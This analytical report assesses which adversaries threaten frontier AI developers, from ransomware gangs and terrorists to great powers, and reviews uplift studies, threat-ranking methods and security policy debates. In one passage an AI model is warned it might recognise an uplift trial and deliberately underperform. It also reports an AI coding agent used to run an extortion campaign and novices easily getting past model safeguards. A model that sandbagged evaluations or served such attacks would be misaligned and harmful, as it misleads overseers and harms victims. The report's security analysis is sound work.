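Most non-state attackers want money, attention or mass harm, and there is far less public evidence about those who want mass harm. Thousands of cases involving criminal gangs come to light each year, partly because a gang that wants a ransom has to contact its victim. Hackers who want attention announce what they have done. Groups that want to kill large numbers of people have made only a handful of serious attempts with chemical or biological weapons, so analysts rely heavily on the history of the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo and on experiments with volunteers.

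### Ransomware and Jaguar Land Rover

Ransomware gangs break into an organisation, encrypt or copy its files, and demand payment. The security company Black Kite counted 7,551 victims between April 2025 and March 2026, according to Help Net Security's *Ransomware in 2026* (2026). Sixty-one new gangs appeared in the same period, and 146 were active by June 2026. Such counts rely on websites where gangs name their victims to press them to pay, so they probably include some false claims and leave out victims who paid at once.

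*Enterprise ransom demands nearly double with median hitting $2 million* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that the median ransom payment by large organisations was $1.54 million in a survey by Sophos, another security company. RAND's OC3 level covers operations with budgets of up to $1 million, so one such payment would fund an OC3 operation against the next target.

The most expensive cyberattack in British history began on 31 August 2025, when hackers got into the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover. Its factories stopped for nearly six weeks. ITPro's *Former NCSC head says the Jaguar Land Rover attack* reported that the Cyber Monitoring Centre, a British non-profit, put the cost to the economy at £1.6 billion to £2.1 billion, excluding any ransom. Computer Weekly's *Jaguar Land Rover attack to cost UK £1.9bn, say cyber monitors* reported that the attack harmed more than 5,000 other organisations.

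It is less clear who attacked Jaguar Land Rover. A loose collective of hackers first took credit. In June 2026 The New York Times traced the attack to Russian hackers, in an article that also ran in The Star as *A US$2.5bil whodunit* (2026). Investigators had not determined whether the hackers worked for the Russian government, had its tacit approval or acted on their own, according to The Next Web's *Russian hackers were behind the Jaguar Land Rover attack* (2026). In Infosecurity Magazine's *Russian Hackers Accused of Destructive Cyber-Attack on Jaguar Land Rover*, Cynthia Kaiser, a former senior FBI cyber official, said there were several reasons to suspect the Kremlin. The case is therefore strong evidence of how much damage such an attack can do, but weaker evidence of what a gang can do without a state's help.

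Gangs also have some reason to attack AI developers. Dragos, an industrial security company, found that extortion was moving from encrypting files towards stealing them, according to Help Net Security's *Ransomware gangs don't need control system access to disrupt industrial production* (2026). A gang that extorts companies by threatening to publish stolen files could do the same with a stolen model. Some criminals already target AI companies, including the Russian-speaking gang that attacked about thirty of them in four days. But most gangs pick easier victims, and Black Kite found that companies with annual revenue of $50 million to $100 million made up the largest share of victims.

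RAND's experts thought that getting past physical access controls was probably infeasible below OC4. In May 2026, however, the FBI warned that a gang called Silent Ransom Group had begun sending people into offices to pose as IT technicians and plug in USB drives. An ordinary office is much easier to enter than a guarded server room, so the warning doesn't overturn RAND's scores, but developers shouldn't assume that only states will try to get in in person.

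### Extortion with an AI model

In August 2025 Anthropic described a criminal who had used Claude Code to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including healthcare providers, emergency services and government bodies. Claude looked for weak systems, collected passwords, chose which files to copy, read the victims' financial records to work out what they could pay, and drafted the ransom notes. The criminal threatened to publish the data rather than encrypting it, and some demands exceeded $500,000.

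Anthropic concluded that one person with an AI model could now do work that used to need a team. The case is good evidence that the method gets people into networks, but Anthropic published no total for ransoms paid, so there is little evidence that it makes money. As with GTG-1002, nobody outside the company has been able to check the logs.

Anthropic also described a second criminal, who sold ransomware for $400 to $1,200 a copy and seemed unable to write its core parts without Claude. His case may matter as much as the extortionist's, because his customers needed even less skill than he did.

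AI's effect on ransomware as a whole is harder to measure. The figure in CBS News' *AI linked to 84% of ransomware attacks, new report finds* (2026) is weak evidence of how much AI helped, because a "link" could be anything from a well-translated email to an automated break-in.

### Hackers who want an audience

In March 2022 Lapsus$, a loose group made up mostly of teenagers, published about 37 gigabytes of Microsoft's source code, including code for its Bing search engine. Microsoft said the hackers had gained limited access through a single account. A few weeks earlier they had stolen data from Nvidia and demanded that it remove limits on using its graphics cards to mine cryptocurrency, which suggests that they weren't interested only in money.

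Lapsus$ relied on cheap, well-known methods. It bought stolen passwords, tricked phone companies into handing over people's numbers, and offered to pay employees for access. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel that reviewed the group in 2023, was struck by how easily it had got into well-defended companies. One member, 17-year-old Arion Kurtaj, broke into the games company Rockstar while on bail in a hotel and posted clips from an unreleased game. A British court heard that he had used the hotel television, an Amazon Fire Stick and a phone.

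Microsoft played down its loss because its security does not depend on keeping its code secret, but an AI developer's security does depend on keeping its weights secret. A teenager who wants to impress other hackers has a strong motive to publish a stolen model, so a weak attacker of this kind could do more harm than a spy who kept the model hidden, at least if no comparable open-weight model exists.

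In April 2026 Bloomberg reported that members of a private online chat group were using Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had offered only to selected organisations because of its hacking ability. They had reportedly used a contractor's access and guessed where the model was hosted. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a supplier. The users gained access to the running model but did not steal its weights, and they reportedly wanted only to try it out. The case suggests that amateurs with the right contact can reach a restricted model through a supplier, whereas the gang that directly targeted an unreleased Claude model got nothing.

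### Aum Shinrikyo and the record of mass harm

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult with assets of hundreds of millions of dollars, made the best-documented attempt at mass killing by a non-state group. It recruited scientists, bought land and equipment, and spent several years working on biological and chemical weapons. Its biological programme failed. In 1993 members sprayed anthrax from the roof of a Tokyo building, but they used a harmless vaccine strain and nobody fell ill.

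The chemical programme got further. In 1994 the cult released sarin, a nerve agent, in the city of Matsumoto and killed eight people. In March 1995 it attacked the Tokyo subway with an impure batch made in a hurry, killing 14 people, including one who died of her injuries in 2020, and injuring thousands. The cult had meant to produce sarin by the tonne, but its factory never worked as planned.

Richard Danzig and colleagues interviewed imprisoned members for a 2011 study by the Center for a New American Security, a think tank. They attributed much of the difference between the two programmes to tacit knowledge, the practical skill people learn by doing and cannot easily get from a book. The 2001 anthrax letters, which killed five Americans, fit this explanation. The FBI blamed them on a US Army scientist who had worked with anthrax for years, though he died before any trial.

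These cases support the conclusion that money and determination are not enough, but there are too few of them to estimate the chance of success precisely. Suppose non-state groups have made ten serious attempts to kill thousands with a biological weapon and all of them failed. If each attempt had a 10% chance of success, all ten would fail about 35% of the time. If each had a 25% chance, all ten would still fail about 6% of the time. The record is better evidence that few groups try, and it comes almost entirely from the years before anyone could ask an AI model for help.

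### What terrorists do with AI

Supporters of Islamic State have used AI since at least 2024 to make propaganda, including news bulletins read by invented presenters. Lone attackers have used chatbots for research. On 1 January 2025 a serving American soldier blew up a Tesla Cybertruck outside a hotel in Las Vegas, and police found that he had asked ChatGPT about explosives. In May 2025 a man bombed a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, and the FBI said he had used an AI chat program to research explosives. In each case only the attacker died.

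OpenAI said that ChatGPT had given the Las Vegas attacker information that was already public. If so, the case shows that attackers use AI for help, but is weak evidence that AI makes them more dangerous. Public cases may also give a misleading picture of terrorists' plans, because police and intelligence services keep secret much of what they know about failed plots.

A terrorist group that wanted an unmonitored model would not need to steal one, because it could download an open-weight model. According to Zhang's master's project on attacker profiles, OpenAI found in 2025 that its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b scored only 1.2 percentage points below its best closed model on a test of practical biology knowledge.

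### Two trials with novices

An uplift study compares what people can do with AI and without it. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) recruited 57 people with little or no experience of complex biology experiments for *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*. Participants worked on eight sets of difficult questions and computer-based tasks relevant to biosecurity, spending up to 13 hours on the longest. Some could use leading AI models and the internet, while others had only the internet.

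The study's headline result, that novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate, is a ratio of odds. Accuracy itself rose from about 5% to just over 17%, which is about three and a half times as high. The questions were hard for specialists too. On a virology test, experts without AI scored 22%, compared with 28% for novices with AI and 5% for novices without it. The models often scored higher alone than when novices used them. About nine in ten participants with AI reported no difficulty getting past its safeguards.

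In a long virology task where participants were given the scientific paper they needed, those with AI did no better than those without it. Much of AI's benefit elsewhere may therefore have come from helping people find the right information.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested laboratory skill instead. They gave 153 novices eight weeks in a laboratory to attempt five tasks that imitate the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus. They randomly assigned 77 to use AI and the internet and 76 to use the internet alone. Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed the three core tasks.

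So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The researchers calculated that it had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Pooling results from all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. AI users also tended to get further through each procedure. But both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because it is easier to learn a manual technique by watching it done.

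The same contrast appears in smaller studies. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists an Anthropic trial that measured a 2.53-fold uplift for Claude Opus 4, and an eight-person laboratory study, also by Anthropic, that found no evidence of uplift. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) reports a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory whose results leaned in favour of AI, but it had only ten participants.

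### From test scores to a real attack

A test score covers one part of an attack. An attacker also has to obtain materials without raising suspicion, do the laboratory work, produce enough of the weapon and release it effectively. Hong and colleagues gave participants a laboratory and materials, and did not require them to combine the tasks into one project.

If an attack has five independent stages and a novice has a 20% chance of completing each, the chance of completing all five is about 1 in 3,000. If AI raises the chance at the planning stage to 80%, the overall chance becomes about 1 in 800, which is four times higher but still small. The same help would have done much less for Aum Shinrikyo, which already had scientists to do its planning and failed at later stages. AI that could also improve the laboratory stages would have a much larger effect, because the gains multiply.

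*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) similarly finds large uplift for information but low, uncertain uplift across the whole chain of an attack. It also warns that a model might recognise an uplift trial and underperform, which would make the model look safer than it is.

Many developers still test only the planning stage. Reflection, for example, compared its Beam model with Kimi K3 by asking novices to write plans for reconstructing a dangerous virus with the models' help. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) acknowledges that nobody tested the plans in a laboratory.

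*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, is the most direct attempt to link a laboratory trial to real harm. They asked 77 forecasters and specialists how likely it was that a human-caused outbreak in 2028 would kill at least 100,000 people or do $1 trillion of damage. The median estimate was 0.3%, rising to 0.7% on the assumption that a future version of the trial found that AI made novices five times as likely to succeed.

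On these judgements, a fivefold gain in the laboratory would roughly double the risk of a disaster. The estimate includes accidents, which novices' lab skills may affect differently. The forecasters had also predicted the trial's results badly. Their median forecast was that 27% of the novices with AI would finish, and the median among virologists was 40%.

Both trials used models from 2025, and models have improved a lot since. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate. It is best read as a measurement of mid-2025 models, not as a limit on how much AI can help.

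### Where these groups fall on the OC scale

These grades are for the ability to steal a model, not to do harm with one.

| Attacker | Level | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Ransomware gang | OC2 or OC3 | Depends on whether it attacks at random or picks a target |
| Jaguar Land Rover attackers | OC3 | OC4 if a state helped |
| Lapsus$ | OC2 | OC3 once it had paid an insider |
| Extortionist using Claude Code | OC2 by headcount | Output closer to OC3 |
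| Aum Shinrikyo in 1995 | OC3 | Had the money for OC4 |
| Las Vegas and Palm Springs bombers | OC1 | No sign that either could hack |

Aum Shinrikyo had more relevant skill than its failures suggest. In 2000 Japanese police found that software companies run by its followers had written programs for the Defence Agency, other government bodies and dozens of companies. Most of the customers had not known who their supplier was. A similar group today could gain access to an AI developer by winning a contract.

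### Why numbers matter

Most of these attackers would probably fail against a frontier developer, but there are many of them. If each of the 146 active ransomware gangs made one independent attempt with a 2% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeded would be about 95%.

Real attempts are not independent, because gangs buy the same stolen passwords and use the same software flaws. A developer that fixes one weakness therefore stops many of them at once. If all 146 depended on a single weakness that the developer had a 2% chance of leaving open, the chance of a theft would be 2%. The true figure lies between the two and depends on how varied the gangs' methods are. New gangs and AI tools probably add variety.

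The risk of mass harm also depends on the number of attempts, which AI may increase more than it increases each attempt's chance of success. Suppose 1,000 people a year tried to make a weapon, each with a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a disaster. The yearly risk would be about 1%. If AI made each of them 1.4 times as likely to succeed, the risk would rise to about 1.4%. If AI instead persuaded ten times as many people to try, the risk would be nearly 10%.

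The figures are invented, but Hong and colleagues did find that a larger share of the AI group started the laboratory tasks, though the share that finished was no larger.

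## Judging the evidence and ranking the threats

Public sources disagree about which class of adversary poses the greatest threat, largely because they count different things. American intelligence agencies rank great powers as the top cyber threats, while Microsoft finds that most attackers are after money. Both can be right, so an analyst has to decide what to measure before ranking adversaries, and then allow for each source's biases.

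### Two sources, two orders

In their March 2026 Annual Threat Assessment for Congress, U.S. intelligence agencies called China the most active and persistent cyber threat to American networks and Russia a persistent, advanced one (U.S. Intelligence Community, 2026). They described North Korea's cyber programme as sophisticated and agile, and noted that Iran's past successes had come against poorly defended targets and weaker opponents. Ransomware groups and other non-state hackers came last.

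Microsoft (2025) counted the cases its incident-response team, which organisations call in after a break-in, handled between July 2024 and June 2025. Among cases where the team could work out the attacker's aim, 37% were data theft, 33% extortion, 19% destruction or ransomware, 7% building infrastructure for later attacks, and 4% espionage alone. Microsoft added the extortion and ransomware figures and concluded that money drove at least 52% of these incidents (*Extortion and ransomware drive over half of cyberattacks*, 2025).

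The 4% may understate espionage, because spies steal data too and some of the 37% may be espionage that the team could not identify as such. If all of it were, the espionage share would be 41%. The true figure is probably well below that, but it can't be determined from these counts. The 52% has a smaller problem, because the 19% includes attacks meant to destroy systems, and not all of those attackers want a ransom. Elsewhere Microsoft uses the same counts to support the claim that criminals carry out the "vast majority" of attacks. That may well be true, but the counts are not enough to establish it.

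Microsoft's figures for July 2025 to June 2026 may reflect more state activity. Government bodies received 27% of attacks, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft* (2026), up from 17% in the first half of 2025. After the United States, the countries hit most were Israel, Ukraine and Taiwan. A year earlier, Britain was second and Taiwan shared tenth place. Hostile states have special reasons to target those three countries that gangs lack. Microsoft also found that more than 63% of intrusions ended in the theft of sensitive data, according to Adnkronos' *L’AI porta il cyberconflitto a velocità macchina* (2026), but this does not help distinguish gangs from spies.

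The agencies were judging how capable and determined each adversary is and what it could do to the country, whereas Microsoft was counting cases. In Microsoft's count, a small firm locked out of its files for a week would count the same as the theft of a weapons design.

### Ranking the three classes

| Measure | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of attacks | Non-state actors | Great-power rivals | North Korea and Iran |
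| Reach into well-defended organisations | Great-power rivals | North Korea and Iran | Non-state actors |
| Worst harm, if AI helps attackers mainly with planning | Great-power rivals | North Korea and Iran | Non-state actors |
| Worst harm, if AI also helps with laboratory work | Non-state actors | Great-power rivals | North Korea and Iran |

The first row is based on the thousands of ransomware victims each year, far more than any public count of state operations. The order of the other two classes is much less certain. North Korea's remote workers send out thousands of job applications, and an analyst who counts each one as an attempted intrusion would probably rank North Korea above China.

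The main evidence on reach is RAND's expert scoring and the record of Chinese and Russian intrusions into telephone networks and Microsoft's email. Another reason to rank North Korea above the gangs is that its growing use of insiders threatens better-defended targets, according to the U.S. Intelligence Community. AI has not yet closed the gap in reach. In most of the campaigns that Microsoft observed up to mid-2026, people still chose the targets and ran the most complex intrusions, Help Net Security reported.

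The last two rows are more speculative. A great power has the chips, scientists and armed forces to make full use of a stolen model. North Korea has fewer of these, but it has chemical and biological weapons capabilities, which American intelligence thinks it might use in a conflict. Terrorist groups have mostly failed at producing and releasing such weapons, so they rank third if a model helps only with planning. A model that could guide a small group through the laboratory work would remove their main handicap, and they are the least restrained of the adversaries. Such a model would add less to what a great power can already do.

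The non-state class ranks first in the top row because of criminal gangs and first in the bottom row because of terrorists, who are a different group of people. Presenting the assessment as Director of National Intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard counted at least three Islamist terrorist attacks in the United States in 2025 and at least 15 disrupted plotters, according to ODNI's *DNI Gabbard Releases 2026 Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2026). An analyst who averages the rows will plan for an imaginary adversary that attacks as often as a ransomware gang and has a terrorist's aims. It is better to keep the rows separate and to split the class wherever the evidence allows.

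### How the evidence misleads

Defenders probably discover a far larger share of extortion cases than of espionage cases, so their records overstate extortion relative to spying. If they discovered 90% of extortion cases and 10% of espionage cases, a recorded ratio of 52 to 4, or thirteen to one, would come from a true ratio of about 58 to 40, or less than one and a half to one. These discovery rates are hypothetical, but RAND's experts described most serious state attacks as undisclosed.

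This bias shows in how long operations run before anyone finds them. If a state starts ten operations a year and defenders take an average of three years to find each one, about thirty are under way undetected at any time. Volt Typhoon spent five years inside some networks, which suggests that a three-year average is plausible.

Security companies also see mainly their own customers. Microsoft's response team learns about a break-in when the victim asks for help, but a ministry may ask its own intelligence service instead, and a small firm may ask nobody. Counts depend on how a company sorts its cases, too. In its 2025 report, Microsoft traced 11% of that year's cases to attacks on public-facing applications, but in 2026 it gave 15% for the same year. The 2026 report also shows phishing rising from 7% of cases to 23%, while other social engineering fell from 15% to 7%. Together they rose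 from 22% to 30%, so some of the jump in phishing may be relabelling. Large shifts between similar categories and revised figures for past years are both signs that the sorting has changed.

A third problem is that many of these companies sell protection, which gives them a reason to make threats sound serious. Microsoft, for example, uses its response-team data in a document on its marketing site, with links to its security products. The effect on the ranking depends on the customers. A company that sells to ordinary businesses gains by stressing criminals, since few businesses believe that China is after them, while one that sells to governments gains by stressing states. Counts made for another purpose, such as court records and insurance claims, are a useful check, as are findings that embarrass the company that published them.

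Attributions can be wrong because of carelessness. Gabbard told Congress about an operation in August 2025 in which "cyber actors" used an AI tool to extort governments, hospitals and emergency services. Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026) described it as run by China. Gabbard blamed no country in her written Senate testimony or when she described the case to the House a day later. It appears to be the extortion case that Anthropic attributed to a criminal. The reporter may have confused it with GTG-1002, but anyone counting attacks from press reports would have added one to China's total and left one out of the criminal total.

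Attackers also plant false clues. Malware that disrupted the opening of the 2018 Winter Olympics in South Korea contained traces that pointed to North Korean hackers, but in 2020 American prosecutors charged Russian military intelligence officers over the attack. Great powers have reason to look like smaller states or gangs, and Iran has posed as a group of activists, so public records probably overstate what weaker adversaries can do. Because code is easy to copy, an attribution is more reliable when it also draws on evidence that is hard to fake, such as payments traced over several years or a source inside the group.

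Finally, official reports serve the government that issues them. Gabbard said the 2026 assessment followed the priorities of the President's National Security Strategy, so the agencies' list of top concerns for the American homeland starts with organised crime, drug trafficking and migration, and puts great-power competition fifth. A reader who took that order as a ranking of cyber threats would reach the opposite conclusion from the agencies' own cyber chapter.

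The wording can also change with policy. According to the Senate text of 18 March 2026, Iran had made no effort to rebuild its uranium enrichment since the American strikes of June 2025. On 19 March, Gabbard (2026), in *DNI Gabbard Opening Statement as Delivered to HPSCI*, told the House intelligence committee that before the new war Iran had been trying to recover from the damage and still intended to rebuild. The first version fits the claim that the 2025 strikes had succeeded, and the second fits the case for attacking again. An analyst should look for such changes between statements or editions and ask whether new evidence explains them.

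### Criticism of the 2026 assessment

Some critics think the assessment plays down China. Montgomery and Yang (2026), in *What the 2026 Intelligence Assessment Gets Right—and Wrong*, praised its analysis of the cyber landscape but criticised it for hedging on specific current operations. They work for the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a think tank that favours a hard line on China and Iran, but a comparison with the previous edition supports their criticism. That edition named Volt Typhoon and discussed the break-ins at telephone companies, as MeriTalk reported at the time. The 2026 cyber chapter mentions neither, although nobody has announced that the hackers are gone.

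The sharpest criticism of the U.S. intelligence agencies' assessment concerned Taiwan. The agencies judged that China does not plan to invade in 2027 and has no fixed timeline for unification, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Intelligence* (2026). Captain James Fanell, who spent nearly thirty years in American intelligence, told The Washington Times (2026) that it was "blatantly wrong" to assert that the Communist Party has no plan to take the island. He was criticizing a stronger claim than the agencies made, since they also say that China is building the ability to seize Taiwan by force. The dispute matters for AI security because a government preparing for war soon would accept more risk in stealing or sabotaging a rival's models.

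Critics also complained about omissions and changes in structure. Defense One noted that the agencies said almost nothing about AI's role in disinformation and election interference, which intelligence chiefs had discussed at length in 2024. Russia Matters' *US Intel on Russia* (2026) pointed out that regional chapters had replaced the separate ones on China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, which makes it harder to compare the four.

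OODA Loop's *Why Restraint Defines the 2026 Threat Assessment* defended the assessment as a consensus document, arguing that ranking adversaries by a threat score would not serve its purpose or help the public. That is a fair description of this kind of document, and a good reason for developers not to use the assessment's order as their own ranking of threats. The assessment's AI chapter covers competition, chips and the use of AI in war, but does not mention the theft of models, which is the issue that matters most to a developer.

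### Probabilities and confidence levels

American intelligence has rules meant to limit some of these problems. Intelligence Community Directive 203, usually called ICD 203, sets standards for analysts' work, such as describing the quality of sources, separating evidence from assumptions and considering alternatives. It also ties words of likelihood to ranges:

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 1–5% |
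| Very unlikely | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% |
| Likely | 55–80% |
| Very likely | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | 95–99% |

Confidence is different from probability. Analysts grade it as high, moderate or low according to how good the evidence and reasoning behind a judgement are. For example, an analyst can be highly confident that a coin has a 50% chance of landing heads. Under ICD 203, analysts should not put a confidence level and a probability in the same sentence, because readers confuse the two. Anthropic's "high confidence" that the Chinese state was behind GTG-1002 therefore describes the quality of its evidence, not a numerical probability.

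The rules only affect the sentences to which analysts apply them. The 2026 assessment forecasts that state and criminal hackers will "almost certainly" continue hacking, which assigns a probability of at least 95% to something hardly anyone doubts. Its more useful judgement, that China is the most active and persistent threat, has neither a probability nor a confidence level. The bands are also wide. A developer's expected loss is almost 50% larger if calculated from the top of the "likely" band rather than the bottom, so the developer should ask for numerical probabilities.

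### Comparing rival explanations

Analysts tend to settle on one explanation and collect evidence that fits it. Richards Heuer, who spent decades at the CIA, proposed a remedy called analysis of competing hypotheses. The analyst lists every plausible explanation and asks how likely each piece of evidence would be under each one. The analyst sets aside evidence that fits all of them equally well, however impressive it is, then looks for the explanation with the least evidence against it, not the one with the most in its favour.

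The method is popular, but its record is mixed. In 2018 David Mandel, Christopher Karvetski and Mandeep Dhami compared intelligence analysts trained to use it with colleagues who had no set method, on a task with known correct answers. The analysts with no set method were slightly more accurate. Averaging several analysts' answers and correcting for their usual errors helped much more. The list of explanations is still worth making, at least to identify evidence that proves nothing, but one analyst's grid can't replace several independent estimates.

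### Structured expert surveys

Organisers can collect those estimates through a structured survey. They put a precise question to each expert privately, so that the most senior person does not set the answer. They then circulate the estimates and reasons without names, let everyone revise, and publish the middle value with the spread. Some use a method developed by the mathematician Roger Cooke, which adds questions whose answers the organisers already know and gives more weight to experts who do well on them.

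RAND's scoring of attack routes had some of these features. But surveys cannot create knowledge that the experts lack. The forecasters who greatly overestimated how many AI-assisted novices would finish a laboratory trial were answering a structured survey. Theft by states is even harder to judge, because there are few known cases to test anyone on, and the experts with the best information may not be free to explain their answers.

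### Testing one claim

Experts could agree that "a great power will try to steal frontier weights within a year" and mean different things by it. A suspected Chinese group sent malicious emails to OpenAI's staff in 2024, and anyone who counts that as an attempt on the weights will think the claim has already come true. A stricter version is that, before 5 December 2027, the Chinese or Russian government will order an operation meant to copy the weights of a closed frontier model from its developer or from a company that hosts it. A failed attempt would count, but distillation and general spying on the company would not.

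There are at least three explanations for the lack of any public case of a state stealing model weights: states have tried and kept it hidden, they have concentrated on know-how and model outputs instead, or they have judged that the weights are not worth the risk of exposure while open-weight models are only months behind. The lack of a public case fits all three almost equally well. Salt Typhoon and Volt Typhoon show that state hackers are capable, but all three explanations assume this, so the campaigns don't help distinguish them. Large-scale distillation by Chinese companies weakly favours the second, but the evidence rules none of them out.

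The estimate then depends mostly on whether an attempt is worth the effort. RAND estimates that a leading state can run more than 100 standard operations a year, and only a few companies have frontier models. It would be surprising if China, which wants to lead the world in AI by 2030, targeted none of them for a whole year, so an 85% chance that it tries seems reasonable. Russia has less use for a frontier language model and is fighting a war, so 40% may be too high. The chance that at least one of the two countries tries would be 91% if their decisions were independent, but could be as low as 85% if the same events drove both.

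An attempt is very likely, as ICD 203 uses the term. Confidence in that judgement is low because there is no confirmed case, and the judgement rests on what these governments would gain and could afford. A survey could improve it by including people who have seen classified evidence and by asking about China and Russia separately. A successful attempt is less likely, and so is a top-priority OC5 operation.

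The public would probably not find out about an attempt to take a model's weights. If the chance of an attempt is 90%, and the chance that an attempt becomes public within the same year is 15%, the chance of a public report is about 13%, which ICD 203 would call very unlikely. A year without a report should lower the original estimate only from 90% to about 88%. The claim is therefore almost impossible to score, and experts can be wrong about it for years without anyone knowing. Survey organisers can partly get round this by also asking a question with a visible answer, such as whether the US government will, before the same date, publicly accuse a state of trying to take a model's weights, and by tracking which experts do best on such questions.

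## The policy dispute over which adversary to plan for first

Analysts who agree that China is more likely than any terrorist group to steal a frontier model can still disagree about which adversary developers should plan for first. Some would start with terrorists and small hostile states, because they are hard to deter and affordable security can keep them out. Others would start with China, because one theft could wipe out the American lead in AI. Measures that might stop Chinese intelligence cost far more than those that would stop a terrorist group, and some strategists think the more expensive measures would also make a clash with China more likely.

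### The case for starting with terrorists

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) sets out the first view at length. Dan Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit. Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang was then running Scale AI, which supplies training data to AI companies.

"Superintelligence Strategy", a 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, separates adversaries by what restrains them. It argues that if one country came close to building superintelligence, defined as AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental tasks, its rivals would fear for their survival and sabotage the project. Because every great power can foresee this, none can safely bid for dominance. The paper calls this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.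 Rivals' possible responses escalate from spying on a developer's staff to secret interference with training, open cyberattacks on data centres, physical strikes and finally threats against targets unrelated to AI.

Hendrycks and colleagues consider "rogue actors", meaning terrorist groups and small pariah states, too unpredictable for this kind of deterrence, so they would limit what these actors can obtain. They think the public release of a model that could help build weapons of mass destruction may be a far greater threat than its theft by a superpower, because a release is irreversible and would make the model available to the people most likely to use such weapons.

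Their second argument concerns the drawbacks of trying to keep out the strongest states, which could take years of extreme effort. They write that at most American AI companies, at least one researcher in ten is a Chinese national, and many of the others would struggle to get a security clearance. Removing these people would send talent abroad, and the remaining researchers would have to move to an isolated site. Rivals would also see a fortified project as a bid for dominance. Hendrycks has summed up the advice as "terrorist-proof security over superpower-proof security", and he sets the target at SL3 or SL4 on RAND's scale.

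The third argument is that rivals share an interest in keeping dangerous AI from terrorists. Washington and Moscow cooperated during and after the Cold War to keep nuclear material out of other hands, because neither government gained if a terrorist got it. Hendrycks and colleagues want similar cooperation on AI. They propose tracking advanced chips, checking the identity of customers who want access to dangerous capabilities, and agreeing internationally not to release the weights of any model with an expert virologist's skills. Most of these measures have little to do with preventing theft, so a developer whose weights could not be stolen would still have done only part of what they ask.

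The paper recommends protection against well-resourced terrorists and insiders who would leak a model on principle, all of whom fit OC3, but North Korea's best hackers are on the border between OC3 and OC4. A developer that stopped at SL3 could therefore be open to attack by a country that Hendrycks and colleagues apparently count among the rogue actors. A developer that aimed for SL4 would already be paying for some of the protection it needs against China.

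### The case for starting with China

The best-known statement of the opposite view is *Lock Down the Labs*, part of the 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness* by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. He most fears the theft of a model that can do AI research by itself, just as it begins to speed up its own development. With it, China could catch up even from far behind, and the United States would then have to race, losing the time it needed to make its own systems safe. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one or two years leaves a reasonable margin for safety, but one or two months leaves none.

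He considered protecting know-how more urgent than protecting weights, because developers were already working out the methods that later models would use. He estimated that stealing these methods would be worth as much to China as a computing cluster ten or more times larger. He also mentioned terrorists, Russia, Iran and North Korea, but mostly as further reasons for the same measures. These measures work against theft, because a system that can keep out China's best hackers can keep out weaker ones too, but they don't stop a terrorist who has an ordinary account or downloads an open-weight model.

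Aschenbrenner argued that a 10% slowdown from strict security would hurt a company only if its competitors refused to accept the same slowdown. If every American company accepted it, he argued, the country would keep 90% of its speed, but without security it would lose its whole advantage.

This comparison assumes that theft is certain without the measures and impossible with them. Suppose instead that strict security only lowers the chance of theft, and that it slows research by 10% for two years, a loss of about 2.4 months of progress. If a theft would wipe out a twelve-month lead, the security is worthwhile once it lowers the chance of theft by 20 percentage points. If the lead is only five months, about the gap that thezvi estimated for Kimi K3, it has to lower the chance by 48 points. Aschenbrenner expected American companies to be years ahead, and his case is weaker if they aren't.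 It becomes stronger again if a company has an unreleased model much better than anything on sale.

He also predicted that American companies would leak key breakthroughs to China within 12 to 24 months, a period that ended in mid-2026. A narrow gap between the two countries' models fits his prediction, but distillation, published research and good Chinese engineering could also explain it.

Sella Nevo, who led RAND's study of AI model weights, proposes preparing for China without committing to the full cost yet. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, he calls for a two-to-three-year national programme to develop the tools for SL5, the level meant to withstand a leading state's top-priority operations. Nobody would have to use the tools until a model became important enough. He calls this "optionality" and says it would not in itself slow AI down.

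The programme would begin with a feasibility study and small pilot data centres that could run models but not carry out their main training. In an emergency, these could also protect a model whose importance became clear only after training. Full-scale centres would follow, owned by the government and funded with tens of billions of dollars. Every quarter, the NSA, the military's Cyber Command and the CIA would attack important AI systems as a foreign state would, using previously unknown software flaws and physical break-ins.

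Nevo's main argument is that the United States would be years from being able to protect these systems even if its security depended on doing so tomorrow. War on the Rocks (2025) carried the same argument, that secure data centres and supply chains take years to build while AI models improve within months. If that is right, a government that waits for proof that China is the main danger will start too late.

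### Amodei's order of dangers

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, also puts China first, but his reasons have little to do with theft. Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay from January 2026, says that people should probably worry substantially more about established powers using AI to seize control than about small groups using it to destroy. He then lists the powers that worry him, in order of severity:

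1. the Chinese Communist Party
2. democracies with leading AI industries
3. undemocratic countries that host large data centres
4. AI companies, including his own

North Korea hardly figures in the list because it has no significant AI industry.

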